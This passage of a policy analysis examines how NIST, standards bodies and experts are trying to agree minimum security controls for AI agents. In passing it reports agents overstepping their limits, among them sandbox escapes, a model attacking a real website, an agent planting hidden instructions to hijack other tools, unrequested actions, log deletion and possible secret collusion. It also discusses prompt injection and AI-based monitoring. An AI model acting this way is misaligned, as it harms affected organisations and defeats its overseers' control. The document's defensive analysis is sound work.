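CyberScoop reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models in test environments, because the tests produce more data than people can read. The agencies advise against relying on AI systems alone. Experts who spoke to CyberScoop favour a mix of human oversight, technical controls and AI. This seems right, but it doesn't settle which events a person must see. A sensible minimum would be to send a person every alert about an outside connection or a changed permission and leave the routine transcripts to software.

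Critics also say that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too much on a few little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, for audits, and ask why they don't hire established security or incident-response firms. The critics have a point about the network faults in these cases, which a conventional security tester should be able to find. But judging why an agent left its task is a different skill, and METR has more experience of it than most security firms, so an audit of a serious incident probably needs both skills.

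### What "uninstructed" leaves out

The agencies distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. In a control incident, the AI system is the source, and neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent. In a cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target. Both can happen at once, as in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI had a control incident and Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident. A control incident can also involve no hacking, for example when an agent makes an unauthorised payment.

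Because the term excludes harm caused by prompt injection, a company could have a hundred leaks like the support agent's in a year and truthfully report no control incidents. However, a footnote from NIST, NSA and CISA excludes only incidents whose "primary cause" is an injection. If the agent leaked the data as the attacker asked and then deleted the logs without being told to, the deletion might still count.

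A company has to stop the agent, revoke its credentials and save the evidence whether the agent obeyed an attacker or left its task unprompted, and it may not learn which happened until the investigation ends. The distinction is therefore a poor guide to the first hour of a response, though it is reasonable for research because the two agents have different faults. NIST is considering covering the two kinds of incident in separate parts of its main response guide, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Prompt injection would presumably belong in the first.

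Some of the 2026 cases don't fit the definition neatly. In OpenAI's test with Irregular, the operator told the model to attack a named target, and the model attacked a real website with that name. Either the operator could be said to have directed the attack by mistake, or the operator's policy was obviously to leave real websites alone. The agencies' examples of control incidents include exploiting a misconfiguration introduced by human error, which favours the second reading.

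Agents that attack other agents raise a similar problem. The agent in the UK AI Security Institute's tests planted hidden instructions meant to hijack other people's coding tools. If one of those tools had obeyed, the event would have been a control incident for the institute and probably a prompt injection for the tool's owner, even though no person had planned the attack.

A near-miss creates a risk of a control incident without causing one. This category is narrower than the everyday word suggests, because a control incident need not affect anyone outside. An agent that escapes its sandbox and then does nothing has probably already caused a control incident, and OpenAI's earlier escapes would count as control incidents too. It would be a near-miss if a tester found an open internet connection before any agent used it.

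Near-misses should be more common than serious incidents, so they could reveal weak controls sooner, but only if companies describe them consistently enough to compare. Eurasia Review's op-ed proposes that each report state the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it and what effects followed. A small company could fill in those five fields for its support agent in a few minutes.

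### Affected organisations and identity records

TechRadar's columnist complains that the agencies wrote for the companies that run the agents and neglected the organisations the agents affected. None of the victims in the column was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The columnist also objects that the monitoring practice covers the model, harness, host and network but omits identity records, which log the account, token or delegated permission someone used. A deployed agent acts through such accounts, and the system that receives its request writes its own log, which the agent normally can't alter.

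Mitiga, which the columnist co-founded, sells detection and incident response for cloud systems, so it would benefit if companies collected and searched more of these logs. The argument about dates still holds. The columnist says that companies typically keep such logs for 90 days. OpenAI's notice to Australia after 84 days would have left six days to secure the evidence, and after Google's four-month delay the logs would have been gone. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Keeping identity logs for six months would have covered all three delays.

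The agencies tell operators to revoke credentials they control, but this doesn't revoke a token that the agent obtained in someone else's system. The affected organisation has to revoke that token and look for anything the agent left behind, such as a new application with access to its data, because the AI developer can't do either.

The agencies would reply that their aim was narrower. According to ExecutiveGov, the document addresses agents that act without instruction during training and evaluation, and NIST says that future phases may cover agentic AI further. The document also addresses victims, since operators are supposed to accept reports from outsiders, notify affected parties and share timelines and transcripts with their response teams. It cites a separate report by CISA and NIST on protecting identity tokens. The criticism is therefore fairer as a warning to deployers who might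 adopt the ten practices unchanged than as an objection to the document itself.

NIST has since acknowledged much of the gap. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice from early November, announced a report on a May workshop and listed how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants wanted better control of the accounts agents use, and contract terms that require vendors to report incidents. They also thought that isolating one computer might not contain an agent that can reach many connected services, so responders would have to revoke its permissions instead.

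The same workshop found that conventional monitoring, including identity monitoring, may miss prompt injection. A log of the hijacked support agent's queries can help an investigator work out which records left the system, but it may not trigger an alarm, because the queries look legitimate.

### An audit of 30 agents

Audits can look for missing controls before an agent causes an incident. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues at the company Algen.AI, 2026) proposes grading a single release of an agent from 0 to 7 "stripes". The scheme checks 40 capabilities in 12 areas, such as whether a run has a limit, whether consequential actions need approval and whether the agent protects secrets.

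The scheme gives each capability a rating from 0 to 3 for how good the control looks, and a separate grade for the evidence that it works. The lowest evidence grade is for documentation, such as a manual saying that the support agent can email only the address on the customer's account. Code that enforces the rule is better evidence, a recorded run in which the software blocks another address is better still, and independent testing is the best.

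An agent earns one stripe for every 12.5 points of a score that weights severe risks more heavily, but it must also pass three gates, on basics, safety and demonstration. Documentation and code alone can earn it at most two stripes. To earn more, it must show the safety behaviours in actual runs, so good marks elsewhere can't make up for an untested safeguard.

Naik and colleagues tried the scheme on 30 public Python projects, using only their code and documentation. Fixed tools collected the evidence, language models rated it, and fixed rules turned the ratings into a level:

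| Result | Projects |
|---|---|
| Two stripes | 1 |
| One stripe | 17 |
| Undecided, because the models had not seen the necessary files | 12 |

Without evidence from runs, no project could have earned more than two stripes, however good its controls were, so these results don't mean that the agents were insecure. Naik and colleagues revised the rules after seeing the first results, and say their findings describe the assessment method, not the quality of the projects.

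In repeat tests, the language models gave 27 of 30 projects the same level when they judged the same evidence again, but nearly every project was either undecided or at one stripe, which makes agreement easy. When the models saw different evidence about the same project, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. An auditor who lets the vendor choose the files could therefore get a different answer from one who chooses them independently. A baseline should specify which files and records the auditor must see.

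Naik and colleagues have not yet calibrated the scheme or shown that agents with more stripes cause fewer incidents, but they propose a validation study. The scheme's distinction between kinds of evidence is useful even without the stripes. Their literature search suggests that existing tests rarely cover security controls. Among the 103 agent benchmarks they registered, a keyword search flagged only 8 for authorisation, 11 for consequential actions and 3 for memory security.

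The 2026 breaches show why the evidence grade matters. OpenAI's model attacked a real website from an environment that was described as having no internet access. An auditor who accepted that description would have marked the control as present, but asking for a recorded attempt to reach the internet would have revealed the connection.

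## How consultations, expert panels and standards bodies have tried to agree a minimum

The incidents of 2026 showed that basic controls were sometimes missing, but nobody has the authority to require those controls of every agent. Researchers, NIST and several standards bodies have instead tried to agree on a minimum, mostly by asking experts and companies what agents need. The answers are good evidence of what informed people believe but much weaker evidence that a control works, because people who have read the same papers can share the same mistake.

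### A workshop that set no priorities

Nichols and colleagues published the results of their workshop in June 2025. They thank 12 experts by name and others who preferred to stay anonymous. Participants split into groups on agent architecture, measurement, and the future of cyberattacks. The organisers asked them which threats worried them most, which security goals mattered, and which technical limits were slowing progress in the field.

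The organisers sorted the answers into three "pillars": protecting agents from outside attack, protecting the data and goals that users entrust to them, and protecting everyone else from agents built to do harm. Each pillar contains a long list of actions, from a parts list for each agent to "honeypots" (decoy systems that lure malicious agents into revealing themselves). The organisers labelled each action as an open problem or as a need for research, engineering or communication, but they did not rank the actions, so a company securing a support agent could not tell whether to start with the parts list or the honeypot. Nichols and colleagues say that their conclusions were not formally peer reviewed and may not reflect the views of everyone they consulted.

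Participants did agree strongly that the field needs a shared, configurable environment for testing agents. Without one, researchers cannot compare defences side by side. The environment would have to resemble the places where agents work, such as company networks, cloud servers and power grids, and any developer should be able to use or reproduce it. AgentDojo's simulated office and bank are much simpler. The organisers also left a question for later meetings about which security tasks are critical but unlikely to become products, which helps explain the gap. A realistic public model of a power grid is probably one of those tasks.

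### A ranking that one vote could change

A year later, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, did rank what the field should do. Nichols and Sella Nevo, who had both led the 2025 workshop, were among the authors, so the two exercises are not independent. The study covers the security of advanced AI in general, including the theft of models, and had four stages:

1. The researchers interviewed five experts, out of 30 they had invited, and listed about 60 possible projects.
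2. At a workshop, 14 people added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven came from industry, four from government and three from civil society.
3. Seven more experts rated how much effort each project would take.
4. Two researchers counted the public efforts already under way on each project.

Cost-effectiveness was a project's average importance divided by its average effort and then by one plus the number of existing efforts. Among the final 68 projects, technical standards for AI security ranked seventh in the published cost-effectiveness table. Their score was the eighth highest, but the table leaves out a higher-scoring project on audit protocols that already appeared under importance. Frameworks for controlling what agents are permitted to do ranked third for importance.

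These rankings could easily change because Gekker and colleagues converted a rating of 5 into 100 points, a 4 into 10 and a 3 into 1 before averaging. A project's average therefore depends almost entirely on how many people gave it a 5. The published averages and spreads are consistent with five of 12 raters giving permission frameworks a 5 and four of 14 giving standards a 5. If that is right, one more person raising standards from a 4 to a 5 would have moved them from outside the top ten for importance to sixth place. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the small groups and the stretched scale make the results sensitive to individual judgements.

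The same pattern implies that ten of the 12 raters gave permission frameworks at least a 4. That is better evidence of agreement than the frameworks' third-place ranking, and it is consistent with the design argument for placing limits outside the model.

The cost-effectiveness formula also suits research better than standards. Permission frameworks scored only 0.03, compared with 0.54 for standards, partly because the formula lowers a project's score when others are working on the same thing. It gives each effort an equal share of the credit. A second standard may be worth less than an equal share, or even do harm, if buyers have to choose between two incompatible lists. The ranking can't show whether NIST or ETSI should write something new or join an existing effort.

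### Three questions and a matrix

Gekker and colleagues say that anyone writing a standard has to answer three questions: which components need protection, what threatens them, and what counts as adequate protection in context. They treat the third as a research problem. It is also the difficult question for an agent baseline. Most experts could list the support agent's components and threats in an afternoon, but the published guidance still sets no pass mark for its tests.

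They propose a matrix with security objectives on one side and components on the other. The initial objectives are redundancy, supervision, isolation, and identity and permissions. The components include hardware, containers (packages that run software in partial isolation), networks, models and data. A working group would decide which controls belong in each cell. For example, isolating containers should apply everywhere, while duplicate hardware may be practical only for critical infrastructure.

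The matrix would show gaps and could separate universal controls from those for higher-risk systems. Its starting list of components omits tools, the most important component for agents. A group could fill in every cell for the support agent and protect its network and data without considering who the agent can email. Gekker and colleagues invite others to extend the matrix, and tools would be the obvious addition. They also want standards to specify things an auditor can measure, such as how quickly a monitor detects an attack and how often it raises a false alarm, instead of requiring "adequate" protection.

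### Who ran the study

Three of the study's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, model evaluation and security audits. Two of them founded the company and own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for monitoring agents. Gekker and colleagues disclose all this and say adopting their recommendations could expand the market for both companies' products. RAND gave independent reviewers the disclosure and asked them to check whether the method could favour the authors' interests.

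The results do not seem designed to promote Irregular's services. The most cost-effective project was a free library of security resources, which would do little for Irregular's revenue. But specifications for top-tier red-teaming came second in the published table, and those could increase its revenue a great deal. Irregular also ran the faulty evaluation scenario behind several of the 2026 breaches, so it has practical knowledge of the problem as well as a commercial interest in it. The reviewers could check the method, but not whether participants would have answered differently if the organisers had nothing to sell.

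### What NIST asked

NIST's request for information in January 2026 reached far more people. NIST gave anyone 60 days to comment and published the responses. It asked 24 questions in five groups and marked nine as priorities for people with little time. Two of the nine were about measurement. One was how developers could find and assess threats while building an agent, and the other was how to assess the security of a particular agent when not every threat applies to it.

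NIST also asked what documentation a model's developer should give to companies that build agents on it, and which disclosures might create new vulnerabilities. Another question was how much progress companies had made in undoing an agent's unwanted actions. These questions are useful for a baseline because the support agent's owner knows little about how OpenAI or another provider trained the model.

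NIST asked about good practice, not about which controls should be compulsory or what failure rate would be acceptable. A respondent who recommended sandboxes might well oppose requiring one for every agent. The responses are good evidence of which controls people consider important, but not of which ones they would require as a minimum.

NIST decides what to do with the comments without holding a vote. This lets it ignore large numbers of similar letters, but outsiders can't easily tell how it weighed the objections.

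### Who answered, and what they agreed on

The fullest independent account is by Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. They count more than 80 substantive filings. Several positions recur across companies that otherwise compete:

- NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents and not build a separate one. This was the most common position, and its supporters include Amazon, Microsoft and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.
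- Indirect prompt injection is the leading threat, and a model's own resistance is not enough.
- Agents need least privilege, isolation and monitoring while they run.
- Human oversight should increase with an agent's autonomy and with the stakes. Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without any checkpoint.

In NIST's own summary, Riggs and colleagues also found wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that security worries are holding back adoption. Respondents wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

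The 80 filings represent fewer than 80 independent opinions. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each filed, and so did the Frontier Model Forum, to which all five belong. Many respondents also cite the same research. For example, CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation both seem to rely on the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues. The agreement on limits outside the model is real, but much of it is based on a few experiments and one argument.

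People who agree on a general control often disagree about how to specify it. Nearly everyone recommends isolation, but Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent, argues for virtual machines over containers because containers share the core of the host's operating system. A baseline that required only a "sandbox" would allow either. That may be acceptable in a minimum, as long as an assessor tests whether the agent can escape the sandbox.

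Respondents also want different levels of reliability. The Princeton researchers argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that work 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. Trade associations such as BSA and TechNet generally asked for voluntary guidance that does not prescribe methods. The CCIA (2026), another technology trade association, wants a "deliberate, risk-based approach" that follows NIST's existing work, but that phrase does not settle which controls to require.

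### A think tank's case for an identity floor

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank, opposes a universal set-up in its response but still wants a minimum. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) list ten factors that determine an agent's risk, including its input channels, its permissions, the reversibility of its actions and the quality of its logs. They conclude that "there is no universal configuration", since two agents on the same model can differ greatly in risk.

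They do call for one common minimum, a way for agents to verify one another's identity. Google's Agent2Agent protocol protects messages as they travel between agents, but it doesn't show the receiving agent who built the sender, which model it uses or how its harness works. Suppose a courier company's agent asks the support agent for a customer's address. If agents' identities were verified, the support agent's owner could at least refuse requests from unknown developers.

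Verifying the identity of the courier's agent would not show that it is behaving properly, since a hijacked agent keeps its name and credentials. Hayum and colleagues accept that proving an agent has not been hijacked may be very difficult. As a partial answer, they suggest that each agent carry a statement of its purpose, which others can compare with its behaviour. The support agent's owner would still need to limit what even a trusted agent can request.

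Most of the other recommendations from Hayum and colleagues are for research rather than requirements. They want CAISI to study how injected instructions spread between agents, how agents might secretly collude, and how a local failure could cascade through a network. They cite a simulation in which a single compromised agent infected a population of a million in 27 to 31 rounds of one-to-one exchanges, but point out that real networks are much less uniform. The result supports including multi-agent systems in the research programme, but it doesn't help a small company secure its one support agent.

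Other policy groups also filed submissions, including the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another national security think tank. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, argued that solving deeper problems of security and trustworthiness would make people more willing to adopt agents. Industry groups also cite adoption, but usually to argue for lighter rules.

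### What NIST has done with the answers

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, before the comment period had closed. The initiative gathers input through the request for information, a paper on agent identity that was open for comment until 2 April, and listening sessions planned from April on barriers to AI adoption in particular sectors. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists finance among those sectors. NIST also works through its AI consortium, including Task Group 8, but organisations have to join the consortium to take part.

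The identity paper reportedly drew more than 600 responses, a large number for a technical paper. This suggests that companies expect the result to matter, but it doesn't show how many of them agreed.

By early December 2026, NIST's progress on the main requests was uneven:

| Request | Supporters named by Wallsten and Oh Lam | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-specific additions to existing frameworks | Amazon, Microsoft, CSET and others | No agent overlay posted |
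| Verifiable identities for agents | Okta, OpenID Foundation, Cloudflare and others | Ten design tenets, without a conformity test |
| A definition of incidents that fits an authorised agent causing harm | Anthropic and Microsoft | "Control incident" defined in October |
| Benchmarks for agents | Google | Draft advice on running benchmarks |

NIST has not yet met the most common request, which is for an overlay, partly because it is the hardest to meet. NIST can define an incident or describe a good identity system without telling anyone exactly what to install, but to write an overlay it has to choose controls and explain how each one applies to an agent.

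### The missing overlays

NIST published a concept paper for the overlays on 14 August 2025 and opened a Slack channel where anyone could comment as the work went on. NIST proposed covering five uses: generative AI assistants, predictive AI (models that forecast or classify), single agents, multi-agent systems, and the work of AI developers. The plan was consistent with respondents' later request to extend NIST's existing frameworks.

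NIST began with the predictive AI overlay, releasing an annotated outline on 8 January 2026 for discussion at a workshop and taking initial comments until 13 February. It was reportedly aiming for late summer or early autumn for the agent overlays. On 20 October NIST updated the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, but only to announce the new name that the September executive order required. Nearly 16 months after the concept paper, the page still had no draft for single agents or multi-agent systems.

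A federal agency that wants to use the support agent can apply the ordinary baselines, but because of the delay it has to work out for itself which controls limit the agent's recipients and how to assess them. Two agencies may reach different answers.

Even finished overlays might not cover everything. NIST says they will protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. Those goals suit the customer database, but they fit less well when an agent does something unwanted with valid data and permissions, as in OpenAI's example of the unrequested subscription renewal. If NIST intends to extend "integrity" to such cases, it should say so.

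### How four standards bodies decide

Formal standards bodies have fixed rules for reaching agreement, while community projects move faster but have less authority. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has a standards arm called ITU-T, whose Study Group 17 works on security. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project that the standards organisation OASIS Open has hosted since 2024.

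| Body | Who takes part | How it decides | Usual speed | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI | Member organisations that pay fees; national standards bodies vote on European standards | Consensus, or at least 71% of weighted votes | Months for a specification, often more than a year for a European standard | Voluntary unless a law or contract relies on it |
| ITU-T Study Group 17 | Governments, with companies and universities as paying members | Consensus; governments have the final say on texts with regulatory implications | Often years, though the last comment period can be four weeks | Voluntary unless a country adopts it |
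| OWASP | Any volunteer | Project leaders, after open review | Months | None of its own |
| CoSAI | Sponsoring companies govern it; outsiders can contribute | A governing board and a technical committee | Months | None of its own |

Each of the four procedures leaves somebody out. Small organisations can join ETSI and speak at meetings, but they have fewer votes than large members and fewer staff to send. Study Group 17 is the only one of the four in which governments vote as governments, including those of countries that will mostly buy agents from abroad, but it is also the least likely to keep up with agents as they change every few months. OWASP lets a student correct a document written by Google's engineers if the project's leaders accept the correction. CoSAI's sponsors include major AI developers, so the firms that best understand agents also have the most influence over its advice.

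A quickly written text can later become a formal standard. Britain published a code of practice for consumer devices in October 2018, ETSI turned it into a technical specification in February 2019, and the European standard EN 303 645 followed in June 2020. Manufacturers therefore had a short public list 20 months before the standard. The British code of practice on AI became EN 304 223 by a similar route. A baseline for agents could be developed the same way, with OWASP or a national agency writing the short list and ETSI checking whether a broader group can accept it.

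### Where the agreement is real

Participants in the 2025 workshop, respondents to NIST and publishers of existing guidance agree most strongly on a few general controls: tighter limits on what an agent can do, some form of agent identity, and trustworthy records of its actions. These groups overlap, but they also include firms that would profit from very different solutions. Several companies that sell logging tools, for example, endorsed a rival's sandbox despite having no obvious reason to do so.

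People agree that measuring agent security matters, but they agree on little else about measurement. The workshop's participants wanted a shared test environment, Google asked NIST for benchmarks, and Gekker and colleagues want requirements that an auditor can verify. None of them specified the result an agent would need to pass. There is slightly more agreement on identity. Many respondents agree that each agent needs its own credentials, but GoDaddy, which sells internet domains, wants to tie agents' names to domains, while Okta, which sells identity software, wants agents treated as "first-class digital identities".

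Wallsten and Oh Lam think standards could harm competition if NIST picked one identity design, because every other firm would have to build to it and the winner would gain a lasting advantage. They don't see one group of firms capturing the process at present, because the respondents make models, cloud services, identity tools and sandboxes, and no single layer dominates. Booth and his co-authors avoided favouring one design in their ten tenets by describing what an identity system should achieve. NIST's practice guide may bring the risk back, because buyers could treat its example products as the approved ones.

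### Who was missing

The filers that Wallsten and Oh Lam list are mostly technology companies, consultancies, trade associations, think tanks and universities. Some large buyers took part, as the list includes JPMorgan Chase and a bankers' association. It includes no hospitals, city governments, consumer groups or trade unions. Some of these may have filed, since the list also omits CNAS and the Future of Life Institute, but they were evidently not prominent.

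Small firms had little more say. ACT, an association of app developers, was the only respondent to warn directly that guidance written for the largest cloud companies could shut small developers out. This matters for a minimum because one test of a good baseline is whether a small organisation can afford to comply. Neither the 2025 workshop nor the ranking study asked small firms as a group what a control would cost them. The seven experts who rated effort considered how hard a project would be for the field, not how much it would cost a shop with one support agent.

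People affected by agents were the least heard. NIST addressed its request particularly to developers, deployers and security researchers, and its listening sessions were about obstacles to adoption, which do not concern a customer whose record leaks. Hugging Face was an exception, though it responded to NIST in March as a company that works with AI and only became a victim in July. A consultation held after that might have given more weight to notifying victims, which the agencies did include among their October practices.

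### Waiting for consensus

There is a good case for waiting, because a voluntary text rarely stays fully voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts, federal buyers and insurers to rely on NIST's agent standards, and Frances Green expects much the same of the incident practices. Pillsbury advises financial institutions to take part early, before the standards influence procurement and supervision. A bad requirement could therefore spread quickly and be hard to remove.

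The lack of incident data comparing controls is another reason for caution. An early list could lead companies to spend their limited security budgets on the wrong items, or to stop once they had implemented everything on it.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Companies are already deploying agents, and without a common list each buyer has to write its own. Hayum and colleagues think adoption will then either stall from excessive caution or continue until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face four months after NIST's comment period closed.

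Some critics doubt that NIST's methods can keep up. An article on longform.social quotes one of them, Phipps, who says NIST took two years to produce its AI Risk Management Framework and mocks the agent initiative because its first concrete result was a listening session. His criticism is a little unfair, since NIST published its identity tenets and helped write the incident practices within eight months of launching the initiative, but it is fairer when applied to the overlays.

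Consensus alone would not provide the missing evidence. Another year of comments might improve the wording, but it would not show whether restricting recipients prevents leaks. An early minimum could help provide that evidence if organisations reported which controls they had adopted and what incidents followed. Google was able to report how many third parties failed MVSP's controls only because a list already existed.

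It is best to decide separately for each kind of requirement whether to set it now or wait. Pass marks for attack tests should wait, because the results still depend too much on the attackers and the scoring. Requirements to use a particular identity protocol should also wait, because they would be expensive to reverse. There is much less reason to delay requirements that specify a result but not a method. For example, a requirement that the company can stop the agent and withdraw its credentials favours neither Okta nor GoDaddy, and a company would have little reason to regret meeting it if a better standard appeared a year later.

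An early minimum should also have a fixed review date and someone responsible for removing items as well as adding them. Committees tend to find adding items easier than removing them, because every item has a sponsor and few people argue for a shorter list. MVSP's rule excluding any control that a secure vendor could do without is a good way to guard against this.

NIST could start before it finishes its overlays. It released an outline of the predictive AI overlay long before any full draft and gave people five weeks to send initial comments. An outline for single agents, limited to the controls that nearly every respondent supports, would give small firms and customers a specific proposal to criticize. Cybersecurity Dive reports that industry groups also asked NIST for reference implementations, working examples that others can copy. For a company with one support agent, a working example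 of a restricted recipient list might be more useful than the finished overlay.
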